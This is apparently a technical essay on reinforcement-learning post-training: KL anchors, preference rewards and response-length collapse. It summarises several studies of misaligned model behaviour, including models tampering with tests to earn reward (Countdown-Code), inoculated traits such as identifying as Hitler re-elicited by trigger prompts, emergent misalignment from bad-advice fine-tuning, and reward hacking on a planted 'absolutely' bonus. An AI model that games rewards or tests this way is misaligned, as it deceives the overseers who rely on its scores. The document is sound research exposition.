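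ProMoT's results fit this account too. It trains a soft prompt to produce the format before changing the model's parameters. When Wang and colleagues instead put an ordinary worked example in each training prompt, the model still scored almost zero on trivia, translation and summaries. But the test prompts also began with worked examples, so the model could not use the presence of an example to identify the kind of task. An explicit request for a single letter would be a clearer cue.

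Tan and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, but *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested the idea with reinforcement learning. Its models could earn the reward by tampering with a test instead of solving an arithmetic puzzle. During training, the prompts ended with "If you do this without errors, the test will pass perfectly." Two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, cheated almost every time when the prompt included this sentence and almost never after the researchers removed it. Short answers might depend on the prompt in the same way, although cheating requires a specific series of actions and stopping early requires only one token.

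The main evidence against inoculation is that the model keeps the trait, and other prompts can bring it out. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports on models whose training data led them to identify as Hitler. After inoculation, no responses did so without a system prompt, but 90% did with the inoculation prompt, and close paraphrases of it also brought the behaviour back. When the trait is brevity, much of this is welcome, because a user who asks for only a letter should get one.

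Requests that merely resemble the instruction could also trigger short answers. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) studied a related method that ties misaligned behaviour to an invented word. Synonyms for the word and prompts that negated the instruction often triggered the behaviour too, though the strength of the effect varied widely between runs. Similarly, a model trained on gambles could answer with only the letter even if a user wrote "Don't just give me the letter".

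Such failures may be hard to predict from wording. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* is one attempt to do better.

In that 2026 study, a suppressed behaviour returned most strongly when a prompt put the model in an internal state close to the one it had during training. Similarity in internal state predicted the revival better than similarity in wording or meaning did. This result is a correlation based on two behaviours in one family of models.

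Leaving the instruction off some training examples can sharpen the boundary. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) compared giving the inoculation prompt to every example with keeping 5% of the data as clean examples under neutral or varied prompts. The effects differed across its six setups. The equivalent for choice training would be to add some ordinary requests with full answers, including a few requests that list options and ask for an explanation.

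## How does a KL anchor protect responses, and where does it fail?

A KL anchor penalises the policy for moving away from the reference model. Unlike adding ordinary requests to the training data, which can also preserve full answers, it needs no example answers. How well it protects length depends on the penalty's weight, β, on the prompts where developers measure the divergence, and on how their software uses that measurement to update the policy.

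### The objective and its optimum

For a prompt x, anchored training maximises the expected reward minus β times the divergence:

J(π) = E_π[r(x, y)] − β D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of his post-training course, finds the best policy by defining a new distribution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all responses, so the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r = β ln π* − β ln π_ref + β ln Z. If we put this into J, the terms in π_ref cancel:

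J(π) = β ln Z(x) − β D_KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum.

For any two responses a and b, Z also cancels:

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] · e^((r_a − r_b)/β)

If the two rewards are equal, the last factor is 1 and the responses keep their reference proportions for any β above zero. For example, the bare letter and the explained answer to the gamble prompt both select A. If the reference model writes the explained answer three times as often as the bare letter, the ratio is also three to one at the anchored optimum. Without an anchor, the reward would not restore that ratio if it drifted by chance. If one response's reward is higher by g, its odds over the other grow by a factor of e^(g/β).

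### The two-style example with an anchor

In the two-style example, the short style is right 90% of the time and the long style 80%, so g is 0.1. The table treats each style as a single option with a fixed accuracy. It also includes a second reference model that uses the short style only 5% of the time.

| β | Short share, from 50% | Mean length | Short share, from 5% | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
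| Before training | 50% | 110 | 5% | 191 |
| 1 | 52% | 106 | 5.5% | 190 |
| 0.1 | 73% | 68 | 13% | 177 |
| 0.05 | 88% | 41 | 28% | 150 |
| 0.01 | 99.995% | 20 | 99.9% | 20 |

At moderate values of β, the KL anchor protects responses much better when the reference model rarely gives short answers. At β = 0.01, how often the reference model gives them hardly matters, because a reward lead of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the short style by about 22,000.

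*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the anchored optimum gives every response some probability if the reference model does, and concludes that the policy can't collapse. The proof is sound, but at β = 0.01 the first model would write a long answer only about once in 22,000 attempts, which is too rare for most users to notice.

The table may also overstate the shortening, because it assumes the model's accuracy within each style is fixed. If the policy can change the probability of each response separately, a small β produces the idealised case that Shenfeld and colleagues describe, where only wrong responses disappear and the short share rises to just 53%. A real model probably falls between these cases, depending on how easily it learns to choose correctly while writing at length.

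Developers can adjust β automatically during training. Lambert describes a controller from early work on RLHF that aimed for a target divergence. It measured the relative error, limited it to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplied β by one plus a tenth of the result. If the divergence stays at twice the target, β rises by 2% per update and doubles after about 35 updates. The controller steers different runs towards similar divergences, but it doesn't specify which behaviour may change. Moving the first model entirely to the short style produces a divergence of only 0.69 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms).

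### Can anchored training favour a single mode?

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that the anchored objective itself often causes the loss of diversity. At a typical low β, small differences in reward become exponential differences in probability, so one kind of response dominates. Equal rewards don't restore variety either. If the reference model writes 95% of its correct answers in one style and 5% in another, lowering β will not make the rarer style more common.

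GX-Chen and colleagues add a bonus to good responses that the reference model seldom writes. Two equally rewarded responses end up equally likely if the rarer one receives an extra β ln(p_common/p_rare), where p_common and p_rare are their probabilities under the reference model. For the 95:5 styles at β = 0.1, the bonus is about 0.29. They report more diverse results without lower quality in language models and in models that design molecules. A bonus for individual responses could favour long answers, because a particular 200-token response is usually far less probable than a particular 20-token one.

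*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising average reward, which the KL term counteracts but does not remove. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by that outcome's current probability, which makes the final probabilities proportional to the rewards. If the short style earned a reward of 0.90 and the longer style 0.80, the short style would then make up 53% of responses, even without a KL anchor.

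A policy that can't represent the optimum may lose variety that the optimum would preserve. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied small bigram models, which choose each token from the previous token alone. With right-or-wrong rewards and a KL penalty, the share of valid outputs approached 1 while entropy fell toward zero for all eight random base models. Other bigram policies stayed much closer to the target distribution, though one produced valid outputs only 43% of the time. Large language models are far more flexible, but training can still improve their choices more easily by changing their style than by making them better within each style.

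### Anchoring the prompts that need protection

A penalty measured only on choice prompts does not directly limit how the model responds to other prompts. In the toy stopping rule, one adjustable number affects every prompt and another affects only prompts that list options. If an anchor on choice prompts keeps those responses at 68 tokens instead of 20, both numbers still rise equally, and responses to other prompts fall from 200 tokens to about 116. An anchor on the other prompts limits only the shared number, so choice responses can shrink to 20 tokens while other responses stay near 200.

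This anchor can detect shortening before the model has written a short answer, because developers can compare the two models' probabilities at every position in a useful 200-token answer. Without an anchor, choice training in the toy example raised the chance of stopping on other requests from 0.5% to 1.6% per token. Over 200 positions, that change alone adds about 1.5 nats to the KL divergence, which gives a penalty of 0.15 at β = 0.1.

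The closest experiment used supervised fine-tuning and studied harmful advice rather than length. *Narrow Misalignment Is Hard, Emergent Misalignment Is Easy* (2025) examines emergent misalignment, in which training a model on harmful examples from one domain makes it misbehave in others. After fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, a model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

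The researchers wanted a model that gave bad advice only about medicine. They first mixed in good advice from other domains, but the model still became generally misaligned when one-sixth of the data was bad advice. When they diluted the bad advice enough to prevent this, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time. They then had GPT-4o write parallel examples in non-medical domains and penalised the fine-tuned model's KL divergence from the original chat model on those examples. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

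When the researchers removed the KL penalty and continued training, the model became generally misaligned again. With a weaker penalty, a model could give no misaligned answers at first but many after the researchers scaled up the fine-tuned parameters, because the penalty had hidden the broader change without preventing it. In choice training, a few normal-length answers to general requests could be falsely reassuring in the same way, especially if another round of training without the anchor will follow.

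Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, in *Selective Generalization* (2025), compared seven ways to protect a model's general behaviour during supervised training. When they trained on bad medical advice, they also had about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Adding those examples to the training mix didn't improve general alignment. Using them for a KL penalty did, and gave one of the best trade-offs between general alignment and learning the medical task. DPO on paired good and bad answers also did well.

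The choice of anchor prompts mattered. In a second experiment, a model learned greatest-common-divisor problems from data in which the user's proposed answer was always correct, and it began agreeing with wrong answers too. Only corrective examples about greatest common divisors prevented this on questions of the same kind; examples about capital cities were too distant to help. The results varied considerably between training runs, but they suggest that an anchor for choice training should include requests close to the choice task, such as a list of options with a request to explain the decision. An anchor made up only of essays and recipes might not protect those requests.

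An anchor on the narrow data can still help on other prompts, because the model uses the same parameters for all of them. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) measured KL divergence on the same harmful examples used for fine-tuning. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers from a 7-billion-parameter model, with one training run per result.

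| Training data | General questions, no KL | General questions, KL | Same domain, no KL | Same domain, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 51.6 | 25.7 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 2.2 | 22.7 | 8.7 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 1.6 | 51.7 | 35.8 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 6.6 |

The KL penalty cut general misalignment by about 90%, but the model also learned less of the behaviour in its training data. Kaczér and colleagues found a more serious drawback on algebra problems that swapped the meanings of the arithmetic operators. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on these problems, while fine-tuning with the penalty stayed at 0% or 1%. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, which were also unfamiliar to the model.

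In a small reinforcement learning test on school mathematics, GRPO raised accuracy from 66.3% to 90.7% without a KL penalty and to 87.7% with one (β = 0.1). Replacing the penalty with occasional batches of ordinary supervised examples gave 91.3% or 93.7%, depending on the number of examples. Those examples also reduced general misalignment in the supervised runs, unlike the mixed data in the other two studies, so an anchor does not always work better than mixed data.

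### A cost on every token

The KL anchor can also encourage short responses, because the divergence of a response is a sum over its tokens. Suppose training has shifted the policy by an average of 0.01 nats per token. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 for a 200-token response and 0.02 for a 20-token response. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, this difference of 0.18 outweighs the benefit of a long style that is 15 percentage points more accurate.

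At the exact optimum, the policy drifts from the reference model only where this increases reward, since it can remove any other drift by restoring the tokens' reference probabilities. During training, however, stopping early can be an easier way to avoid the KL penalty. Stopping is also penalized if the reference model would usually continue. This penalty is small when the reference model often gives short answers, so the anchor gives the least protection to the models most prone to brevity.

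*Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) recommends dividing the summed penalty by the number of tokens. Both responses in the example above would then have a penalty of 0.001. But the averaged penalty is no longer β times the KL divergence of the whole response, so the formula for the optimum no longer applies. Averaging also shrinks the penalty for changing a single decisive token. Doubling the probability of an opening word that leads to one style adds 0.69 nats to the sum, but only 0.035 to the average over a 20-token response and 0.0035 over a 200-token response.

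Summed log-probabilities can favour short responses when they serve as a penalty and long ones when they serve as a measure of success. In DPO, the sum measures how much training has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) explains that a preferred response with many more tokens can therefore get too much credit, which leads to wordy models.

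### The direction of the divergence

The usual KL penalty puts the policy first and is called reverse KL. It penalizes the policy for writing responses that are unlikely under the reference model, while forward KL penalizes it for giving low probability to responses that the reference model would write. Forward KL becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to a style that the reference model still uses, so it seems to protect better against length collapse.

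We can check this in the two-style example. With a forward penalty, the optimal share of style i is β q_i/(μ − r_i), where q_i is its reference share, r_i is its reward, and μ is the number that makes the shares add up to 1. In the table, the reference shares are equal.

| β | Short share, reverse KL | Short share, forward KL | Mean length, reverse | Mean length, forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73% | 71% | 68 | 73 |
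| 0.01 | 99.995% | 95% | 20 | 29 |

The forward penalty keeps some long responses at β = 0.01, but mean length still falls by almost three-quarters. GX-Chen and colleagues warn that forward KL in a reinforcement learning objective has its own optimum, which may not cover every kind of good response. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) argues that neither forward nor reverse KL prevents a policy from settling on one strategy, and that large rewards can overwhelm the forward penalty.

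Some tasks don't require a model to keep every style. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that reverse KL worked better than forward KL for mathematics on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, probably because forward KL kept the model's choices more random than the task required. Lambert adds that reverse KL can also preserve old behaviour, because a policy with several modes can move one toward the new task and leave the others unchanged. Forward KL toward new training data, however, can pull probability away from the old modes.

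### Estimating the penalty

Training software estimates the divergence from sampled tokens. Let q be a token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. Two common estimators are

K1 = −ln q

K3 = q − 1 − ln q

At β = 0.1 in the two-style example, the policy uses the short style 73% of the time, while the reference model uses it 50% of the time. If an opening token selects the style, K1 is 0.38 for the short style and −0.62 for the long one, while K3 is 0.06 and 0.24. Both average 0.11, the true KL divergence, when weighted by how often the policy uses each style. K3 is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample than K1.

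An accurate estimate of the KL divergence can still produce the wrong update. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) compared two ways to use each estimator. One subtracts it from the reward, where it changes how strongly training reinforces the sampled response. The other adds it to the loss and differentiates it directly.

| Estimator and place | Average update | Training on mathematics |
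|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct for reverse KL | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Sometimes unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse of accuracy |
| K3 in the loss | Matches forward KL at each token | Stable |

Putting the k1 estimator of KL in the loss adds noise but, on average, doesn't pull the model toward the reference model, so a developer could raise the KL coefficient β and still have no working anchor. GRPO usually puts the k3 estimator in the loss, so many runs described as using reverse KL actually apply a forward KL penalty to each token.

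Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems and tested them on other mathematics sets and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. Of the two stable arrangements, K1 in the reward gave better results. For Qwen at β = 0.05, its relative advantage over K3 in the loss averaged 19% on the science questions and 6% on mathematics. For Llama, the advantage was 4% on the science questions and 16% on mathematics. In both arrangements, lower values of β gave higher accuracy on mathematics during training.

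Response length also depends on whether the KL penalty is in the reward or the loss. When it is in the reward, a response that stops early is rewarded for avoiding the penalty on later tokens. K3 in the loss pulls each sampled token toward its reference probability without rewarding early stopping in this way. GRPO usually puts K3 in the loss. If the GRPO run on unsolvable problems in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* did the same, a smaller total penalty may not explain why its responses fell below 80 tokens.

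### What the anchor inherits

A KL anchor preserves whatever the reference model does, including its faults. If the reference model answers 95% of requests with a bare letter, and longer answers earn the same reward, the share stays at 95%. If it pads its answers, the anchor preserves the padding. Developers who copy the reference model after an earlier round of choice training may therefore anchor the model to answers that have already collapsed in length.

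Replacing the reference model during training has a similar effect. Shah and colleagues note that regular resets can close the performance gap between anchored and unanchored runs when training uses responses from older versions of the policy. But after each reset, the KL penalty is measured from a model that has already drifted. With β = 0.1 in the two-style example, the share of short responses rises from 50% to 73% under the first reference model, 88% under the second and 95% under the third. The divergence from the current reference model can look modest in every round while mean length falls from 110 tokens to about 28.

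### Anchoring or stopping early

In the two-style example, an anchor has the same effect as stopping training early. In the earlier replicator calculation, t units of unanchored training multiplied the odds of the short style by e^(0.1t). Training to the anchored optimum multiplies them by e^(0.1/β). Stopping unanchored training after 1/β units therefore gives the same policy, so 10 units of unanchored training and an anchor with β = 0.1 both give a short share of 73%.

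Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found a similar equivalence in real training. They used a large reward model in place of human judgment and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. When they trained language models against a small reward model, scores from the large one rose at first, then fell as the language models exploited the small one's errors. At a given divergence, adding a KL penalty raised scores from the small reward model but did not measurably improve scores from the large one. The penalty only made the large model's scores level off sooner, much as early stopping would. They caution that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training. They mostly used the defaults for PPO, which already limits how fast the policy moves.

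Gao and colleagues also note that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially within a small KL budget. Length is easy to change in this way. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which studied DPO and related methods, found that models with small KL budgets relied more on simple features such as length. A tight anchor may therefore restrict subtle improvements more than it restricts changes in length.

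The comparison with early stopping covers only one set of prompts and one kind of divergence. Early stopping halts all learning at once, so it can't let choice answers get shorter while keeping essays at their original length. It also fails when the model learns a format before it learns the task, as mT5 did with its "True" and "False" answers. A KL anchor on general prompts can treat choice questions and essay requests differently, which is the strongest reason to use one in narrow choice training.

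### Recipes that drop the penalty

Many recent training recipes have no KL anchor. Lambert reports that developers of reasoning models often removed it to speed up learning, and that the GLM-5 team gave the same reason. Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have neither a KL penalty nor a reference model. For TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and his colleagues found that a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero.

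One argument for leaving out the KL anchor is that a program that checks answers is harder to exploit than a learned reward model. A more urgent problem for agents that take many steps is that the software generating their responses can assign slightly different probabilities from the software training them, and some responses come from an older version of the policy. In TMax, instability grew after about 10 turns and didn't appear below five. Newer methods therefore exclude tokens from the update when the training policy has moved too far from the policy that sampled them.

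This safeguard limits the mismatch within each update but not the total drift over thousands of updates, so a model could gradually shorten its answers without triggering it. The case for dropping the anchor is also weaker when the reward checks only a letter, because even a perfect check gives the model no reason to explain its choice. Long agent tasks usually need more than one short reply, whereas a gamble prompt ends after one, so the success of these recipes is weak evidence about length in narrow choice training.

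## Does adding a preference reward restore useful answers or only longer ones?

A preference reward can make a model's answers better than the reference model's, because training reinforces the sampled responses that score highest. A KL anchor can only keep the model close to the reference model. In a mixed objective, stopping after one token lowers the reward on general prompts, such as requests for an explanation or a letter, provided the reward model gives empty answers low scores. If the reward model instead gives high scores to long answers whatever they contain, adding it may restore length through padding.

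Timing matters too, because training can only reinforce responses the model still writes. At β = 0.01, the two-style example ended with one long answer in about 22,000 attempts. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, trained models on general requests for 120 updates, with 64 prompts per update and eight responses per prompt. Across those 61,440 responses, a model that had already collapsed that far would write about three long answers, too few to learn from. Developers therefore need to add the preference reward before length collapses, or first retrain the model on full example answers.

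### Mixed batches, summed rewards and successive stages

Mixed batches combine choice prompts and general prompts, each with its own reward. This protects responses to ordinary requests. But nothing scores the explanations on choice prompts, so the model may still answer with only a letter when a user asks which prize draw to enter.

A weighted sum applies both rewards to the same response:

total reward = (1 − v) · choice reward + v · preference reward

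Suppose the preference score has weight v, and the bare letter A scores 0.3 while an explained answer scores 0.7. Both pick A, so the explained answer leads by 0.4v, and any positive v favours it. But v can be too high. If a well-explained choice of Draw B also scores 0.7, it beats the bare letter A once v exceeds about 71%.

Developers can also train with one reward after the other. Ending with the choice reward can shorten answers again, while ending with the preference reward can undo what the model learned about choices. Keeping some choice prompts in a final preference stage reduces the second risk, but makes that stage a form of mixed-batch training.

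### How much weight general prompts need

Suppose the model in the two-style example must use the same mix of styles on every prompt. On choice prompts, the short style earns 0.90 and the long style 0.80, as before. On general prompts, a preference reward gives the short style 0.3 and the long style 0.7. If general prompts carry a share w of the total weight, the short style's lead is

0.1(1 − w) − 0.4w = 0.1 − 0.5w

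The lead disappears at w = 20%. The last two columns of the table add a KL anchor with β = 0.1 and a reference model that uses each style half the time.

| Weight on general prompts | Short style's reward | Long style's reward | Short share with anchor | Mean length with anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 73% | 68 |
| 10% | 0.84 | 0.79 | 62% | 88 |
| 20% | 0.78 | 0.78 | 50% | 110 |
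| 30% | 0.72 | 0.77 | 38% | 132 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.75 | 18% | 167 |

Without an anchor, the best policy always gives short answers below 20% and always gives long ones above it. The anchor makes the change gradual. The threshold also depends on how much higher the reward model scores the long style. If the long style scored only 0.1 higher on general prompts, the threshold would be 50%.

This conflict arises only when the model uses the same mix of styles for every prompt. If it can tell the two kinds of prompt apart, it can use the short style for choices and the long style for everything else. At a 20% weight, that policy earns 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86, while either style used everywhere earns 0.78. The 20% threshold no longer applies, because the long style is better on general prompts at any weight above zero. As in the toy stopping rule, mixed training rewards the model for learning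 the difference.

### Preference rewards in large-scale training

DeepSeek combined rule-based and preference rewards in R1, the successor to R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that rule-based rewards for correct answers had left R1-Zero weak at writing and open-ended questions. The developers first trained R1 on example answers, then used reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, then trained it on more examples that included general requests. A final round of reinforcement learning used rule-based rewards on reasoning problems and preference rewards on general prompts.

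| Benchmark | First examples | Reasoning RL | More examples | Final stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (chat) | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (difficult user requests) | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| IF-Eval (precise instructions) | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |

The chat scores rose most in the final stage, and the mathematics score did not fall. The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates, which estimate how often a model would win if the compared answers were equally long, so extra length alone should not explain the rise. But the table doesn't isolate the effect of the preference reward, because the final stage ran for 1,700 steps and DeepSeek included general prompts and preference rewards only in the last 400. DeepSeek found that more steps with that reward could lead to reward hacking, in which a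 model raises its score without improving its answers.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that preference rewards come later because they become feasible only once earlier training has made the model's reasoning solid. This schedule could fail for choice training. Rewards for solving hard mathematics problems had encouraged long reasoning before the preference reward was added, but a choice reward may encourage short reasoning. After 1,300 steps of it, the model might produce few long answers for a preference reward to reinforce.

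Bhaskar and colleagues tested mixing on a smaller scale. Their method, reinforcement learning with model-rewarded thinking (RLMT), has the model write a chain of thought before its answer, and a reward model scores only the answer. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that they had fine-tuned on about 6,000 example answers. One run used chat prompts, another used mathematics problems with a correctness reward, and a third alternated between the two. WildBench, a chat benchmark, has a scale from −100 to 100.

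| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 18.8 | 29.7 | −1.6 |
| Chat only | 19.4 | 52.3 | 38.1 |
| Chat and mathematics in turn | 24.0 | 39.0 | 33.2 |
| Mathematics only | 24.7 | 28.5 | −1.8 |

The alternating run kept almost all of the gain in mathematics and most of the gain on WildBench, but less than half of that on AlpacaEval. It had only half as many chat updates, so the shortfall doesn't necessarily mean that the rewards conflicted. In a separate test, a model trained on about half the chat prompts and no mathematics scored 48.5 on AlpacaEval and 37.4 on WildBench. If that test also halved the number of updates, less chat training explains only part of the shortfall.

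Training on mathematics alone barely changed the chat scores, so there was no collapse to repair. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a preference reward can bring back answers a model has stopped writing, though it does show that two rewards can improve two kinds of answer together.

The preference reward may also help protect the chain of thought, because it rewards good answers to general requests and reasoning helps the model produce them. When Bhaskar and colleagues cut off the model's reasoning after 127 tokens, its average score on three chat benchmarks fell from 35.4 to 27.2. When the reward model judged the chain of thought together with the answer, rather than the answer alone, the average over seven benchmarks fell from 42.1 to 36.4. DeepSeek also judged helpfulness from the final answer alone.

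The researchers had less success when they trained in successive stages, applying RLMT to OpenThinker2-7B, a model that had already learned mathematics by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Its average on four chat and writing benchmarks rose from 37.4 to 40.5, but a related model trained with RLMT and without the earlier mathematics stage reached 42.4. They concluded that running one kind of training after the other is not enough. The two models had different training histories, so the comparison is weak evidence about which order is best.

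RLMT also made models worse at following exact instructions. The IFEval score of a model that began as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 72.3 to 57.1 during reinforcement learning. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute such losses to the reward model, which is poor at detecting whether an answer obeyed a rule such as "do not use commas". "Reply with only the letter" is the same kind of rule, so a preference reward could make a model add explanations that users asked it to leave out. This loss is avoidable, since DeepSeek-R1's IFEval score rose during its final stage.

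### When one reward drowns out another

A weighted sum works as intended only if the two rewards have comparable scales. In one experiment by Bhaskar and colleagues, the reward model's scores had a standard deviation of about 13.6 points (half a standard deviation was 6.81). A choice reward of 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5. If a developer added the two without rescaling them, differences in the preference score would usually outweigh the difference between a right and a wrong choice.

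Mixed batches under GRPO avoid much of this problem because GRPO divides the advantages for each prompt by the standard deviation of that prompt's rewards. But the division also changes the effective weights. In the two-style example, a 0.1 lead on choice prompts becomes about 0.28 standard deviations, and a 0.4 lead on general prompts becomes 2. The favored style then changes at a weight of about 12% instead of 20%. Dr. GRPO omits the division, so developers need to rescale the rewards themselves.

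For several rewards on the same response, a method called GDPO (Group Decoupled Policy Optimization) standardises each reward separately before averaging. If R_j is a response's score on reward j, and μ_j and σ_j are the mean and standard deviation of that reward within the group, then

Z_j = (R_j − μ_j) / σ_j

GDPO's advantage is the average of the Z_j. This removes differences of scale, but a high score on one reward can still make up for a very low score on another. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, call this constraint neglect. They replace the average with a soft minimum:

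A = −(1/k) · ln [ (1/M) Σ_j e^(−kZ_j) ]

M is the number of rewards. When k is close to zero, A is close to the average. As k grows, A approaches the lowest of the standardised scores.

Suppose half the responses to the gamble prompt pick the right draw, so a right choice has Z = +1 and a wrong one has Z = −1. The table compares the two methods, with k = 2 for the soft minimum.

| Response | Choice | Preference | Average | Soft minimum |
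|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right draw, good explanation | +1 | +1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Right draw, average explanation | +1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Right draw, bare letter | +1 | −1 | 0.00 | −0.66 |
| Wrong draw, good explanation | −1 | +1 | 0.00 | −0.66 |

Averaging gives the bare letter an advantage of zero, so training neither encourages nor discourages it. The soft minimum discourages both the bare letter and the well-explained wrong answer.

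Montero and colleagues tested their method on medical questions, using 5 to 17 criteria per prompt as separate rewards. They evaluated the models on HealthBench, which scores medical answers on five qualities. Under GDPO, completeness was the weakest quality at every model size and communication quality scored about three to four times as high, so the answers tended to read well but leave things out. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the best overall score during training, averaged over five runs, was 0.207 with GDPO and 0.254 with the soft minimum. By the end of training, the score had fallen to 0.042 with GDPO and 0.217 with the soft minimum.

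A simpler method sometimes did as well as the soft minimum. In a model with 7 billion parameters, GRPO using a single overall score from an AI judge ended at 0.160, while the soft minimum ended at 0.152. Montero and colleagues also chose k on the same medical domain they used for testing, and found that the results were sensitive to k.

They also warn that the soft minimum can amplify noise from an unreliable reward, because it gives most weight to the lowest score. A length-biased reward model is unreliable because it would give short answers low scores even when they were good, and the soft minimum would then give those scores more weight.

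### How much of the gain is length?

RLHF often lengthens responses, and Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, asked how much of its benefit came from length alone. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO in three settings: WebGPT, with long answers to general questions; Stack, with technical questions; and RLCD, with conversations. In each, they compared an ordinary preference reward with a reward that depended only on length:

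R = 1 − | length/L − 1 |

This reward is highest when a response has exactly L tokens. Another method keeps the longest of eight responses sampled from the starting model. Each cell below gives the average number of tokens, then the win rate against the starting model according to simulated human judges. A win rate of 50% means no improvement.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
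| Starting model | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Preference reward | 230, 58% | 257, 58% | 94, 63% |
| Length reward | 118, 56% | 252, 59% | 98, 64% |
| Length reward, no KL anchor | 167, 53% | 248, 58% | 163, 51% |
| Longest of eight | 141, 48% | 249, 57% | 117, 52% |

The length reward reproduced almost all the improvement from the preference reward. Singhal and colleagues also compared responses of similar length before and after ordinary PPO, and found that only 2% of the gain in reward remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

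On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight responses had more tokens than those from the model trained with the length reward but won less often, so the judges were not simply choosing longer text. Removing the KL anchor also made the length reward less effective in those settings. The researchers suggest that repetitive text would move the policy far from the reference model, so the anchor pushed the model to lengthen its answers by describing more. If they are right, a length reward and an anchor can together produce some useful content even though neither measures usefulness. However, simulated judges can share a bias toward length, so these win rates are an uncertain measure of usefulness.

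The preference for length partly reflects what users want. Lambert notes that average users often like longer, more complete answers, and that reward models learn the average preferences of many raters. He says preference training made the responses of Starling Beta, a 2024 model, longer in a way that helped human raters. In other models, training for chattiness raised chat scores but harmed mathematics or coding. The developers of Olmo 3 chose a checkpoint that was stronger at mathematics, coding and reasoning over those with the best chat scores.

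The RLMT results are similarly mixed. Reinforcement learning made answers about 170 words longer, whether or not the model reasoned first, and win rates rose even after correcting for length. But the answers also gained other features that can please a judge without helping a reader. The share containing self-praise, such as "a comprehensive response", rose by 22 percentage points in the reasoning model and 11 in the non-reasoning model. Bhaskar and colleagues also had people compare answers to 50 prompts in a blind evaluation. The reasoning model's answers beat those of a 70-billion-parameter model 60% of the time, partly because the larger model's answers were very short. On some prompts, including mathematics problems, people preferred the short answers.

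On the forum LessWrong, CBiddulph argued that developers could use preference rewards to train reasoning models on subjective tasks, and pointed to DeepSeek-R1 as an example. A commenter replied that strong optimisation would eventually produce answers that look better to the judge without being better. Bhaskar and colleagues deliberately created a small version of this problem by adding 6.81 points to the reward whenever a response contained the word "absolutely". After 100 updates, about 95% of responses contained it, up from 3% or less, so a flaw in a reward model can spread to almost every answer within a short training run.

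### Repairs to the reward model

Balancing the preference data can reduce length bias. In the datasets that Singhal and colleagues used, people or automatic labels favoured the longer answer only 56% to 63% of the time. The team removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. On Stack, this lowered the correlation between length and reward from 0.55 to −0.09. The policy trained with the new reward model wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than the starting model's 203, and the judges preferred its answers to those from standard training 57% of the time.

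Balancing failed in the other two settings. On WebGPT, it removed the correlation between reward and length, but the reward model then predicted preferences with only 52.6% accuracy, close to guessing. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed. Singhal and colleagues found that reward models learned little from most examples and a lot from a few easy ones, in which the longer answer usually won. Having equal numbers of longer and shorter winning answers doesn't correct this uneven learning. For R1, DeepSeek similarly made sure that preferred and rejected answers had comparable lengths across the dataset.

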